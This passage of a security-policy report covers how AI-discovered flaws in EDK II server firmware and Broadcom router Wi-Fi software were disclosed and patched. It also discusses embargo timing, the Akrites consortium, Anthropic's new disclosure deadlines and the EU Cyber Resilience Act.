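The advisory appeared at least ten weeks before the planned date. HPE, a large server maker, released corrected firmware about three weeks later, according to the dates in AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). That is fast for firmware, but customers still had to install it, and other makers were still preparing theirs. Supermicro is among the companies working with Anthropic on the fix, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old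 hole in the firmware* (2026). Updates are released separately for each server model, and Abdullahi's *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (2026) covers how owners can track the ones they need.

Some servers will never get an update. Kershaw cites the security researcher HD Moore, who expects the flaw to survive indefinitely in systems their makers no longer support.

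An embargo works only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. Google and Anthropic found this one about four months apart, so the secret was less safe than Google could have known in May. Others may have found it too, since an attacker would have had no reason to announce it. One pair of discoveries is too little to calculate a rate, especially since this code was already notorious, but a hypothetical rate shows why the length of an embargo matters. If the chance that an attacker finds a flaw is 5 percent a month, it reaches about 14 percent over three months and 34 percent over eight, roughly the time from Google's discovery to the planned disclosure.

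VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, raises the same concern about Anthropic's long queue of unreported findings. It expects other researchers using AI, and perhaps attackers, to find many of the same flaws before Anthropic reports them.

Walton's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) reproduces a message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that AI services might learn secrets from maintainers who use them to write fixes, and suggested not using the services for flaws under embargo.

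Dropping embargoes altogether would be a mistake for firmware. In the invented example, 66 percent of eight-month embargoes would end without an attacker finding the flaw. If the finder published the flaw on the first day, every attacker would know about it before any maker had an update ready. Independent discovery is still a reason to shorten embargoes and speed up updates.

Long embargoes also fail because many people have to keep the secret. Firmware suppliers, server makers and the open-source project all had to keep a flaw in EDK II secret, and a single public code change revealed it. Kershaw describes other failures from the same month, including Linux kernel flaws that somebody sent to a public mailing list instead of the private one. In 2018, the six-month embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws ended six days early.

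### Broadcom's response

An embargo doesn't help if nobody delivers the fix. Kaiser reported the flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software on 18 July 2026 and set a 90-day deadline. Broadcom replied on 28 July that a fix was available and that Kaiser should tell the makers of affected routers to contact Broadcom. The next day, Broadcom declined to assign a CVE number or to give Kaiser a copy of its notice to router makers.

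Kaiser and Broadcom appear to disagree about whether Broadcom's 2018 fix is adequate. Kaiser says the fix was incomplete and that Broadcom then recommended switching to hostapd, a different program for running a Wi-Fi network. According to Kaiser, switching could solve the problem on the newer Linux-based routers if their makers did the work, but routers that run eCos will never be fixed. Kaiser is the only source here for Broadcom's position.

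Kaiser also took the case to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle flaws. The center closed the case the same day because Broadcom has the authority to assign CVE numbers for its own products and would not assign one. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) still found no CVE number on 19 October. Without one, owners who check their routers against the CVE catalog will not learn about the flaw, and studies that count known router flaws will miss it.

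Kaiser contacted the Belgian internet providers on 29 July. Proximus asked for the full report and held a call with Kaiser in August, but Kaiser received no answer from Orange. On 15 October, the day before the deadline, none of the affected devices had a fix.

Kaiser estimated how many routers from three Belgian providers are affected. The shares below follow from those estimates and the subscriber numbers Kaiser lists.

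| Provider | Subscribers | Estimated affected routers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximus | 2,318,000 | 850,000 | 37% |
| VOO | about 500,000 | 500,000 | 100% |
| Orange Belgium | about 547,000 | 210,000 | 38% |
| Total | about 3,365,000 | 1,560,000 | 46% |

Kaiser has "medium confidence" in these numbers and describes them as rough arithmetic based on the Belgian regulator's data and the providers' announcements about new models. The exploit shows that particular models are vulnerable, but nobody outside the providers knows how many of them are in use. The figure for VOO seems especially uncertain because it counts a router for every subscriber. Even if the true total were half the estimate, about 780,000 routers would be affected. The estimate excludes Telenet, which has about 1,758,000 subscribers, because Kaiser could not test its devices.

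The risk in this case comes mostly from decisions that had nothing to do with AI. Broadcom had known about the flaw for years, and other outsiders had also reported it. But the flaw's obscurity offered more protection when a specialist needed a long time to rediscover and exploit it. AI has made such research faster, so more people have time to look.

### What attackers still need

AI makes it easier for defenders to search for flaws too. Google and Anthropic found the EDK II flaw before anyone had reported an attack, and their work led to a fix that every maker could use. A model can also help a defender remove several flaws at once. Microsoft's researchers used their AI assistant to find one flaw in a bootloader, then to look for the same pattern in other files.

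Finding flaws with AI helps future products most, because designers can have a model review new code before release, as three root-of-trust projects do with Mjolnir. It also protects devices already in use if their makers issue fixes and their owners install them. But when a defender publishes a flaw in a router that will never get an update, attackers can use the information and the owner can only replace the router. The balance between attack and defense therefore depends more on whether a device still gets updates than on which side has the better model.

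Many attacks also require the attacker to be nearby or to know the target in detail. Taking over a server through the EDK II flaw requires both, and it works only during a network boot. However, MadRobot reports that many servers try to boot over the network every time they are switched on. An attacker who has already taken over one computer in a data center may be close enough to carry out the attack.

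Because the Broadcom flaw works only at short range, an attacker can't simply use it against 1.56 million homes from another country, although one person could try many routers from an apartment building or a busy street. The Hacker News notes that Russian state hackers have already attacked a target over nearby Wi-Fi instead of the internet. That effort makes much more sense against an embassy or a company than against an ordinary household. For the owner of a typical home router, flaws that work over the internet are a greater threat.

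A flaw can also be discovered without being used in an attack. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported on 2 December that nobody had recorded an attack using the EDK II flaw, although three public code collections reportedly contained exploits for it. Kaiser reported no attacks using the Broadcom flaw either.

Recorded attacks suggest that attackers have little reason to use a difficult flaw while common passwords still get them into hundreds of firewalls, but most of those attacks involve people looking for easy victims. Spies and others who want access to one particular target will use a flaw if the target's passwords are strong. Firmware suits them because organizations have few ways to monitor activity in it, as Eclypsium's *BTS 80 Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities* points out.

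AI has probably raised the risk most for internet-facing devices that no longer get updates, because attackers can reach them from anywhere and the flaws defenders find in them won't be patched. It has raised the risk less for supported devices that an attacker can reach only from nearby. Nobody has measured either increase.

### Faster fixes and shorter deadlines

Basic security measures would have stopped the FortiGate campaign. AWS advises owners to take management pages off the public internet, replace common passwords and require multi-factor authentication, all of which they can do without the manufacturer. Dragos adds that industrial operators should monitor their control networks, because better AI models will make it harder to keep every attacker out.

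Technology companies have created a body called Akrites to deal with flaws in shared code. About 20 founding members, including AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it on 25 June 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Each member pays a fee and contributes between one and ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The engineers are to form a shared response team for open-source projects and develop a standard way to disclose flaws.

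Akrites plans to receive reports, remove duplicates and false alarms, prepare fixes and coordinate their publication. A participant on an Openwall mailing list (2026) asked whether this would duplicate the private list where Linux suppliers already share embargoed flaws, and another replied that Akrites and the list work at different stages. Matt Wilson of AWS says in the Linux Foundation's announcement that maintainers deserve a coordinated partnership instead of a flood of reports.

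This could help with a project like EDK II, whose network code had no designated maintainer. But Akrites covers only open-source software, not proprietary code such as Broadcom's. It also cannot make a server company build new firmware or make a hospital install it.

Some companies are also shortening the time they keep flaws secret. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027:

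| Type of flaw | Time before Anthropic aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days |
| Any other severity | 45 days |
| Attackers already using it | 7 days |

Anthropic's current disclosure deadline is 90 days. If a fix comes out sooner, Anthropic may disclose the flaw then, but it will usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. Makers working on a fix can ask for 14 more days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw.

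The EDK II dates show how tight this schedule is for firmware. Thirty days after TianoCore added the fix would have been 14 November, only one to three days after the dates on HPE's corrected firmware. Slower makers would have had no fix to offer their customers by then. Under the policy, Anthropic may wait longer if a fix is unusually hard to deploy or affects an unusually large number of systems. Device firmware will often meet both conditions, so these exceptions may matter more for it than the standard deadlines.

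Kaiser thinks AI should push researchers toward shorter disclosure deadlines but kept to 90 days to be fair to the internet providers. A longer deadline might not have helped, since Kaiser says companies have abused extensions in the past, with only partial protection in place after nine months or more. A deadline puts pressure on companies that can deliver a fix, but it doesn't help when the supplier has abandoned the chip.

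Replacement is the practical solution for those devices. The Belgian providers supply the routers, so they could replace them without relying on each customer to understand the problem. At an assumed price of €50 each, replacing all 1.56 million would cost €78 million before delivery and installation. The cost would be lower if the makers of the Linux-based models switched to other Wi-Fi software. A household that bought its own router would first have to learn about the flaw, which is difficult when it has no CVE number.

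Since September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their products, including products already on the market. Its duty to fix flaws covers only products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. A company that sold a router in 2020 must therefore report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but the act does not require the company to fix it.

Nobody has reported attacks using the EDK II or Broadcom flaws, so on the public evidence neither would trigger the reporting duty, no matter how many devices are exposed.
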